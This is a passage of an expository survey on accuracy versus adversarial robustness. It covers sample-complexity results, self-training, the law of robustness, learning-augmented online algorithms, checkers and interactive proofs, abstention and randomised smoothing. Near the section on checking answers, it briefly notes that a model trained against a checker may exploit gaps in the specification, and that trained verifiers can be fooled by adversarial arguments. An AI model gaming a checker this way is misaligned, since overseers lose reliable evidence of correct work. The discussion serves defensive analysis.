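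After one training example, each weight is a true value of +1 or −1 plus noise of typical size 4.5. On a new ordinary input, the effects of that noise mostly cancel, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. An opponent who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can exploit every weight, including its noise, and accuracy falls to about 58%. After ten examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to about 1.4, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time even under attack.

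The factor of about √d in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed cap ε. More generally, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d. For 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55, but this does not mean that robustness takes 55 times as much data. The amount also depends on the cap and on unknown constants, which is why ten examples were enough here. With a cap below about 0.034, the theorem requires no extra examples.

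How many extra examples robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either −1 or +1, so a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value to the nearer of the two. Robust learning then needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to their networks, the networks needed far fewer training digits to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously, the step made no significant difference.

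### Using images without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples in the two-cloud model do not need labels. They used self-training, in which an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled examples and then labels the rest. A second classifier then trains on all the examples. For neural networks, this second stage uses adversarial training.

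The first classifier's labels can be quite poor. If it is wrong a third of the time, the wrong labels cancel half of the contribution from the right ones, but the average still points in roughly the right direction, and the noise around it shrinks with more examples. Robustness mainly requires a classifier to keep the same answer when an ordinary input changes slightly, and unlabelled images show where the ordinary inputs are.

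On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues compared the effects of adding images with and without their true labels. Adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave 94.7% standard accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack, with changes to each pixel capped at 4/255. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised these figures to 97.1% and 86.0%. Including the true labels added only another 0.4 points to each, so nearly all the benefit in this case came from the images themselves.

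For CIFAR-10, the extra data were 500,000 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. A classifier selected them, because most images in that collection fall outside CIFAR-10's classes. Using only 100,000 of them gave about half the gain, so returns diminish.

### How correct examples can reduce accuracy

More data does not always help, even if every example is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a three-dimensional problem. In a numerical version, the true rule is y = 2x₁ + x₃, so x₂ is irrelevant. The three features are uncorrelated, and over ordinary inputs the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₂² is 10.

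Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + x₃, and a learner fits its training examples using the smallest possible coefficients. From one example, (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1, it learns y = x₃. The coefficient of x₁ is too low by 2, so the mean squared error is 2² × 1 = 4. Adding a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2, changes the learned rule to y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The coefficient of x₁ is now too low by only 1, but the coefficient of x₂ is too high by 1, and x₂ varies much more than x₁. The mean squared error rises to 1 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 11.

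The second example narrows down the possible rules, but the preference for small coefficients leads to a bad choice among those that remain. A third example that determined the remaining coefficient would remove the error. Adversarial training could cause a similar error if the altered images force a network to fit local detail and it fills in the rest badly.

Self-training reduces the error in this case because the learner can use unlabelled inputs to estimate how much each feature varies. Among the rules that fit both examples, it chooses the one whose predictions on ordinary inputs stay closest to those of the first rule, y = x₃. A large coefficient on x₂ would change those predictions a lot, so the learner gives x₁ a coefficient of 20/11 and x₂ only 2/11. The mean squared error falls to 4/11, or about 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear rules with noiseless answers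 and unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never produces a rule with a higher standard error than the one it starts from. The resulting rule's robust error is also no higher than its standard error.

Their results on CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8/255, show a smaller but substantial improvement.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
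| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy for each robust method, but it did not close the gap. In the fairest comparison, between models that used the same unlabelled images, the robust ones were still 4.6 and 6.7 points below the ordinary one in standard accuracy. When the opponent could rotate and shift images instead of altering pixels, robust training did not lower standard accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

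Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy by less as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training went from helping standard accuracy to hurting it as data increased. These observations could both be right. In a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the accuracy loss under a weak opponent first grows with more data and then disappears. Under an opponent strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss persists even with unlimited data.

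### The law of robustness

A robust model may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions so closely that it has fitted some of the noise in their labels. They proved that, under certain conditions, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

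$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the amount of noise.

The proof counts functions. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at most points, for much the same reason that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Such a function is unlikely to match randomly assigned +1 and −1 labels. The chance that a given function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

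CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. If the law applied directly, a model with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 would need some 150 million parameters. A model with only 50,000, one per image, could still fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √3,072 ≈ 55. Each fourfold increase in parameters halves this lower limit. If a model outputs +1 at a training image and a negative output means the other class, a constant of 1 guarantees that no change shorter than 1 flips the answer. A constant of 55 reduces the guaranteed distance to about 0.018, on a scale where typical images are about 1 apart.

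The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, so a high one does not prove that an opponent will succeed. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with a slope that is tiny on average. Size also does not guarantee robustness on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that about n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit, but their model stores every training image and places a smooth bump around it, so it has only memorised its data.

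Bubeck and Sellke also made what they call a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet. They assumed that its images vary in perhaps a hundredth as many dimensions as they have pixel values, and concluded that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But Bubeck and Sellke also mention an estimate that ImageNet images vary in about 40 dimensions. With 14 million images, that would give about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. The law is therefore hard to use as a forecast until someone settles the value of d.

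The law of robustness depends on certain conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) points out that about n parameters may be enough on general distributions, where smooth functions need not be nearly constant. The law may also not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one reduces the required number of parameters by at most a logarithmic factor. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

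A small comparison by Yang and colleagues is consistent with the idea that size helps. On MNIST, the strongest setting of TRADES reduced the standard accuracy of a smaller network from 99.2% to 97.5%. A larger network lost no accuracy, scoring 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% with ordinary training.

### When a small change alters the correct answer

More data and larger models cannot remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that arises because the robustness measure counts wrong answers as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNIST, in which changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people read as a 5. A model that is robust to 20 changed pixels still answers 3, which is now wrong.

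One test used a model with certificates for 87% of the test digits. Each certificate was a proof that the model would keep its original label for a digit as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the digits that researchers altered by hand within that limit, and on 60% of those altered by a program. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the original label even when people no longer considered it correct.

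With a cap of 0.3, people still changed their answer on 26% of the hand-altered digits. That cap is far below the 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between the closest differently labelled digits. The dataset may not contain the nearest image of another class, so distances between its images can overstate how far apart the classes are. This does not refute the claim about separation at the usual MNIST cap of 0.1, which only requires classes to be more than 0.2 apart. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to withstand changes smaller than 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing attacks than ordinary models.

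Choosing a better cap on how much an image may change does not solve the problem, because two changes of the same size can differ in whether they alter what the image shows. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same amount as random noise that leaves the bird recognisable. If the cap is small enough to exclude the pineapple, it also excludes the harmless noise, and a model that is robust within it could still fail on the noisy bird. Raising the cap to include the noise would require the model to label the pineapple a goldfinch. An ideal measure of change would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its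 nearest labelled neighbour.

Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the definition of robustness should change. One alternative is to compare the model's answer on an altered image with the correct answer for that altered image. A classifier that is always right then has no adversarial risk under any cap, so perfect accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. But this definition requires knowing the correct answer for every altered image, which the usual definition avoids by assuming that the original label still applies.

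### Recent training methods

Some recent methods try to reduce the loss of standard accuracy by treating training images differently from one another. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual maximum change. Making smaller adversarial changes to these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its standard accuracy. Making smaller changes to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Part of the usual accuracy loss therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

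Their method uses smaller changes for the borderline images. It also blends two altered versions of each image and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend is an average of its predictions for the two unaltered versions, weighted as in the blend. They report a better combination of accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 recent ones on three datasets. Their theoretical support comes from Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud model, where on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust error. However, methods of this kind usually use modified copies of the training images instead of new images, and copies carry less information than the independent examples in the theorem.

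In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one network on ordinary images and another with the same design on adversarial ones. At intervals, they average the two networks' parameters and restart both from the result. Robustness to attacks that limit the change to each pixel often reduces robustness to attacks that limit the total change to the image, so another version adds a third network to cover the second kind. They report that the merged network substantially reduces both this trade-off and the one between ordinary and adversarial accuracy, while being no larger than any one of the networks it averages. If those gains hold up against stronger attacks, some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is due to making one network learn both tasks in the same way, and that loss could be avoided without more images or parameters.

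## The view that learned skill can be paired with a guarantee

Methods such as *Generalist++* train a single model to be both accurate and robust. A designer can also leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard that limits the harm from its mistakes, as the flag bit does for compression by adding one bit to each file. For other tasks, the safeguard may increase running time, make the result slightly worse when the model is right, or refuse to answer some questions.

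### Random choices that an opponent cannot foresee

Quicksort, the sorting algorithm in Li and Vitanyi's example, involves no learning, but it shows how a random choice can remove a bad worst case. The program picks one item, called the pivot, compares every other item with it, and then sorts the smaller and larger items separately in the same way. If it always picks the first item and the list is already sorted, each round of comparisons removes only the pivot. A million sorted items then take

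$$999{,}999+999{,}998+\dots+1\approx 5\times10^{11}$$

comparisons. If the program picks its pivots at random, the expected number is below 2n ln n, which is about 2.8 × 10⁷ for a million items, or some 18,000 times fewer.

To see why, take two items that are k places apart in the final sorted order. Quicksort compares them only if one of the two is the first pivot it picks from the k + 1 items in that stretch, which has a probability of 2/(k + 1). It always compares neighbours, but it compares items 999 places apart in only one run out of 500 on average. Adding up these probabilities for all pairs gives the expected total. This total is the same whatever order the items arrive in, though an unlucky choice of pivots can still make a run slow.

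In a blog post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to crediting randomness with gains of this kind. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from several "experts", which may be other programs. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm chooses the answer with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. With n experts, the best of which makes m mistakes, it makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A randomised version chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its total weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts and a best expert that makes 20 mistakes, the limits are about 58 mistakes for the original algorithm and 33 expected mistakes for the randomised version.

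Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what each proof assumes the opponent knows. The first limit holds even if the opponent foresees every prediction and arranges the outcomes to cause as many mistakes as possible. The proof of the second limit depends on the opponent not knowing the coin flips in advance. Yudkowsky expected the version without randomness to do better on ordinary problems, where nobody is working against the predictor. A commenter who simulated independent experts found that it did.

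In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness cannot help on average, but argued that it can help in the worst case. For a fixed distribution of inputs, a randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, one for each sequence of coin flips, and at least one of them does as well as the mixture. His worst-case example was a program that reads a string of n bits, exactly a quarter of which are 1s, to find out whether the 1s are all in the left half or all in the right half. An opponent who knows the order in which a deterministic program reads the bits can choose an input that makes it read n/4 + 1 of them, or 250,001 out of a million. A program that reads bits at random positions finds a 1 after four reads on average, whatever the input, and a single 1 is enough to identify the half with certainty.

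Aaronson and Yudkowsky agreed on most of the mathematics but differed over when to plan for such an opponent. Aaronson favored doing so because programmers seldom know what inputs their programs will meet. Where there is a real opponent, Yudkowsky's argument implies that the attacker must not know the seed used to generate the random numbers. If the attacker knows it, the program is in effect deterministic, and the attacker can prepare an input that exploits its upcoming choices.

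Even secret coin flips have a limit, which is known as Yao's minimax principle. Ben-David and Blais (2023), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, state it for any yes-or-no function f with finitely many inputs. If R ranges over the randomised algorithms that stay within a given cost, and μ over the distributions of inputs, then

$$\min_R\max_\mu\Pr[R(x)\ne f(x)]=\max_\mu\min_R\Pr[R(x)\ne f(x)].$$

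The error rate is the same whether the designer chooses an algorithm first and the opponent then chooses the inputs it handles worst, or the opponent commits to a distribution of inputs first and the designer then chooses the best algorithm for it.

In a four-bit version of Aaronson's problem, exactly one bit is a 1, and an algorithm must name the half that contains it after looking at only one bit. It can look at a random bit, name that half if the bit is a 1, and name the other half if it is a 0. It is wrong only when it looks at the 0 in the same half as the 1, which happens a quarter of the time wherever the 1 is. No algorithm with one look can guarantee a lower error rate, because even the best one errs a quarter of the time when the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the four places. Every deterministic algorithm with one look has at least one input on which it always fails.

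Randomness therefore lowers the worst-case error in this example from 100% to 25%, but it cannot lower it below the best error any algorithm can achieve on the hardest distribution. If a task has a true statistical conflict between accuracy and robustness, randomness won't remove it. Randomness also gives less protection against an opponent who can try again. If each independent attempt has a 25% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. This matters more for a fraud filter, which a fraudster may need to get past only once, than for sorting, where an unlucky run just takes longer.

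### Running a learned method and a safe one in turn

Suppose one method is learned and usually fast but has no guarantee, and another is slower but always finishes. A computer can alternate between them, one step at a time, and stop when either has an answer. The total time is then at most twice what the faster of the two would have taken alone.

For example, a learned heuristic might solve most routing puzzles in a second but run forever on a few, while a complete solver takes up to an hour on any of them. Alternating steps between them takes two seconds on most puzzles and never more than two hours. If the heuristic instead gets nine of every ten steps, the usual time falls to about 1.1 seconds and the limit rises to ten hours. In general, giving the heuristic a share s of the steps multiplies its time by 1/s and the solver's by 1/(1 − s).

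A learned system can therefore keep nearly all its typical speed and still have a worst-case limit, provided the computer can recognise a correct answer. In a routing puzzle, it can check that the proposed route visits every point. Without such a check, the heuristic could stop with a wrong answer and the alternating system would return it. Even with a check, the limit is twice the solver's own running time, which is already impractical on a hard Hamiltonian path problem.

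### Renting or buying with a forecast

For many decisions, a program can't check its answer when it has to decide, because the best choice depends on what happens later. Computer scientists call methods for such decisions online algorithms and measure them by the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future.

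The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, and who doesn't know how many days the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If skis cost 100 units, the skier spends at most 99 + 100 = 199 when 100 would have been enough, so the ratio of spending to the lowest possible spending stays just below 2. Companies face the same choice between renting cloud servers by the day and committing to a long contract.

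*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; revised from a 2018 conference paper) adds a learned forecast of the number of days. A skier who simply trusts the forecast buys at once if it is at least 100 days and otherwise never buys. This is optimal when the forecast is right, but there is no limit on how much the skier can overpay when it is wrong. If the forecast is 5 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 in rent instead of 100 to buy.

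Under the rule, the forecast influences the day of purchase but does not fully determine it. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least b days of skiing, the skier buys at the start of day λb, and otherwise at the start of day b/λ, rounding up in both cases. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200.

If the forecast is for a long season and is right, the skier pays 49 + 100 = 149 instead of 100. This plan does worst when the season ends on day 50, just after the purchase. Renting throughout would have cost 50, so the ratio is 149/50 = 2.98. If the forecast is for a short season and is right, the skier only rents, which is the cheapest option. If the season instead lasts 200 days or more, the skier pays 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100. In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is.

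Kumar and colleagues also give a randomised rule, which draws the day of purchase from a distribution that depends on the forecast. The table compares the two rules for expensive skis, where rounding hardly matters. The ratios for the randomised rule are averages over its random draws, and they assume that whoever sets the length of the season cannot see those draws.

| λ | Fixed rule, forecast right | Fixed rule, worst case | Random rule, forecast right | Random rule, worst case |
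|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.10 | 5.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 10.51 |

At λ = 1, both rules match the best possible rules that use no forecast. A designer who trusts the forecast more can choose a smaller λ. When the forecast is imperfect, the fixed rule's ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT), where η is the forecast's error in days and OPT is the lowest possible cost, so a small error does limited harm.

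The guarantees do not depend on how the forecast was made, so they hold even if the forecaster itself has no robustness. If an opponent corrupted the forecasting model and also chose the length of the season, the fixed rule's ratio would still not exceed 1 + 1/λ.

### Why the forecast has a price

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove that no fixed rule can improve on this exchange. They credit two earlier papers with the same result, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season, and the rule has a ratio of at most 1 + λ whenever the forecast is right. Let t be the day on which it buys. If the forecast is right, the rule pays t − 1 + b where b would have been enough, so

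$$\frac{t-1+b}{b}\le 1+\lambda,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad t\le\lambda b+1.$$

Now let the season end on day t. The forecast was the same, so the rule still buys on day t and pays t − 1 + b, but renting throughout would have cost only t. The ratio is

$$\frac{t-1+b}{t}\ge 1+\frac{b-1}{\lambda b+1},$$

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier must buy by day 51, and the ratio can reach 150/51, or about 2.94.

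Their new result is a matching limit for randomised rules. A rule whose expected ratio never exceeds γ must have a ratio of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)) when the forecast is right. For γ = 2.54 this limit is about 1.27, which equals the figure in the table, so the randomised rule is also the best possible when skis are expensive.

This trade-off between performing well with a learned model and performing well in the worst case is logically necessary. More data or computing power would not remove it, because two seasons that look identical on the day of purchase can call for different decisions. A photograph is different if it already contains the information that determines its correct label.

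How much a designer must give up varies with the problem. In one scheduling problem, a computer runs several jobs of unknown length and tries to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Sharing the processor equally among unfinished jobs has a ratio of at most 2. If a learned model predicts the lengths, the computer can spend a share λ of its time running jobs in the predicted order and the rest on equal sharing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method's ratio is at most 1/λ when the predictions are correct and at most 2/(1 − λ) however wrong they are. With λ = 0.8, these limits are 1.25 for correct predictions and 10 in the worst case.

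For two jobs, Wei and Zhang found a much better method. Its ratio can be close to 1 when the predictions are right and never exceeds 2 when they are wrong, compared with 4/3 for equal sharing. But with n jobs, a method that is optimal when the predictions are right can be n times worse than the optimum when they are wrong. Some of the earlier method's loss came from its design and some from the problem itself, and only the proof of a lower limit shows which is which.

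### Checking the answer

A checker offers stronger protection when the correctness of an answer can be tested. Suppose a trained model reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies the equation

$$18=4\times252-5\times198.$$

A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. If the model had answered 9, it could not have supplied such an equation, because every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The test is equally reliable whether the model is accurate, error-prone or controlled by an opponent.

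Proof checkers apply the same principle to mathematics. The prover writes its argument in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. Checking a proof requires no learned skill, even though finding it may require a great deal. A fault in the prover can't make a false statement pass as long as the checker and the axioms are sound.

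Researchers describe such arrangements in terms of completeness and soundness. Completeness means a competent prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability in some systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that cover every prover strategy from those that only limit the average error over a distribution of tasks. Only the first kind protects against an opponent who can choose the prover's strategy.

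In 2024, Amit and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which are trained to answer questions and to convince a verifier that their answers are correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the verifier as fixed and designed by hand. The verifier checks each answer the finished model gives, possibly over several rounds of questions and replies, so no one has to rely on a high average score in training to judge whether a particular answer is correct.

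The model's ability to find an acceptable proof is still a matter of typical-case performance. An opponent can look for questions on which the model finds no proof, and the system then gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Such failures also reduce ordinary performance. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly but can prove only 80% of those correct answers, a system that releases only proven answers withholds correct answers to 19% of all questions. A better prover could reduce that loss without any change to the checker.

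A sound checker can't establish that someone has formalised the right statement. Suppose a customer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Training a model to satisfy the checker can make this problem worse, because exploiting such an omission is often easier than solving the intended problem.

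When nobody can write an exact checker, the verifier may be a trained model or a person. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies trained verifiers, which can cover tasks that handwritten ones do not. But a trained verifier may have adversarial examples, and an opponent defeats the guarantee by finding an argument that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes a similar point about people, who may make mistakes while reviewing an answer, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

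### Refusing to answer

A classifier with no checker can still limit its errors by refusing some inputs. Refusing everything would prevent all errors but make the system useless, so a guarantee has to limit both errors on the opponent's inputs and refusals on ordinary ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a guarantee against an opponent who may submit any inputs, not only small changes to ordinary ones.

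The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The opponent, who can see the classifier, the training data and the learning method, then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces any number of them. The learner sees the resulting inputs without their labels and decides which ones to answer. The correct rule stays the same throughout.

Rejectron, the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, searches the class of allowed classifiers for one that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree. It then repeats the search, counting only disagreements on inputs it has not yet refused, until no such classifier remains. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

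This limits errors if the correct rule belongs to the class of allowed classifiers. The correct rule agrees with h on every training example, because h fits them all. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs still to be answered, the correct rule would be a classifier of the kind Rejectron searches for, and the method would not have stopped. The method doesn't need to identify which classifier is the correct rule.

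Refusals on ordinary inputs are rare because the method never refuses a training example, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the system answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs that it would refuse are both at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta,$$

whatever the opponent submits. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with nine inputs have d = 10. With a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 2%.

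No one can put a fixed limit on how many of the opponent's inputs the system refuses. If the opponent replaces every input with something unlike the training data, refusing them all may be the right response. But if the opponent replaces 30% of the inputs, the system in this example refuses at most about 32% of all inputs.

The learner has to see the unlabelled test inputs as a group. An opponent who finds one input that causes an error can submit it thousands of times, and each copy may look ordinary by itself even though the cluster is suspicious. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that these unlabelled examples are necessary. A system that must answer each question as it arrives can't use the method directly, though it could review each day's answers together.

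The guarantee limits the share of errors, not the chance that a particular attack succeeds. A 2% limit on a million inputs allows 20,000 wrong answers. That may be acceptable to a platform trying to keep spam down, but not to someone guarding a single valuable account.

The method also needs a lot of data. The error limit ε* shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples, whereas ordinary learning without an opponent needs about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes do require the fourfold increase. If d is one million, which is modest for a modern neural network, bringing ε* down to 10% would take nearly seven billion labelled examples under the formula. The method also relies on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any set of examples, which neural-network training can only approximate.

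The guarantee weakens if the correct rule lies outside the class. When the best available classifier errs on a fraction η of both ordinary and test inputs, errors and refusals together can be as large as the order of √η. Ignoring constants, an unavoidable error rate of 1% could then lead to a combined rate of around 10%. Still, informal methods for spotting adversarial examples have no such guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in 2017 and got past them all.

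### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for one input at a time, and only against small changes. It builds a new classifier, g, from an ordinary one, f, called the base classifier. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value of each pixel.

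A small change to the image can alter the share of each answer only so much, because the noisy copies of the altered image overlap heavily with those of the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g keeps its answer under every change of total size less than

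$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where size is again the square root of the summed squares. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability p.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.64. If the split is 99% to 1%, R rises to 1.16.

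The proof identifies the base classifier whose share of "cat" answers would fall most under a given change. With two classes, this classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. A change of size 0.5 shifts the noise one standard deviation toward the boundary, which moves the share of "cat" answers from the 1.28 point of the bell curve (90%) to the 0.28 point (about 61%). Because "cat" keeps its majority in this worst case, it also keeps it for every other base classifier with the same 90% share. The proof uses no information about the inside of the network, so it holds for networks of any size. Without further information about the base classifier, no larger guarantee is possible.

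Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images and measured how often the smoothed classifier was right and had a certificate of a given size.

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Right with a certificate | Size of change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 19% | 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% | 3 |

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing therefore lowered standard accuracy by about 9 points with the least noise and 32 with the most. More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. These are 2019 figures for one method, so they don't establish the smallest loss of accuracy a certificate requires.

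The certified changes are also small. A change of size 1 can alter one colour value by its full range, or a thousand values by about 8/255 each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 is a change of size about 12, four times the largest in the table. Within the stated size, though, the certificate covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, whereas testing with known attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

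Since nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the certified size can't be much larger than 4σ, because a rare noisy copy outside the sample might still get a different answer.

A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds, and accuracy was 65%. The system gave no answer when the vote was too close to identify the winner reliably, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make this happen more often by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied. Using more copies reduces the number of ordinary images left unanswered but does not prevent this attack.

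The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If g misclassifies a dog as a cat, the certificate for "cat" may still be strong. Keeping an answer fixed is also a mistake when a change alters what people see, as Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show.

### Reasoning tasks without a checker

Image recognition has no checker like those for arithmetic, because nobody has written an exact definition of what makes something a picture of a cat. A program that could reliably test every proposed label would already be a robust classifier, or close to one.

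Some precisely defined tasks have a checker for only one of the possible answers. In the Hamiltonian path problem, a route proves that the answer is "yes", but nobody knows a short proof that always works for "no". Interactive proofs can in principle verify either answer through random challenges, but the known general methods need a prover with enormous computing power.

The board game Go has exact rules, and a program can easily check who won a finished game. Checking that a move in the middle of a game wins is much harder, because the check has to cover every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end. On a full-sized board, there are too many of these sequences to try them all. A checker can therefore prevent a Go program from making illegal moves but usually can't prevent it from making losing ones.

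Software falls between these cases. If someone has written a complete specification, a proof can show that the code meets it for every input. More often, developers have only a set of tests, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input.

Many questions people ask language models have no complete specification. No exact test can show whether a summary keeps what matters, whether a legal argument is persuasive, or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. A forecast can't be checked until the event, although a decision rule like the skier's can limit the loss from relying on it. Parts of an answer may still be checkable, such as a calculation in a business plan or a quotation in a summary, but the plan can be unsound or the summary misleading even when those parts are correct.

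## How adversarial performance is measured

When nobody can write an exact checker for a task or prove a useful certificate, people have to test the system instead. Tests measure typical-case performance well but adversarial performance badly, which is one reason it is hard to settle whether accuracy and robustness conflict. A network that seems both accurate and robust is evidence that they don't, but a better attack may later show that the network isn't robust.

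### What a test without failures rules out

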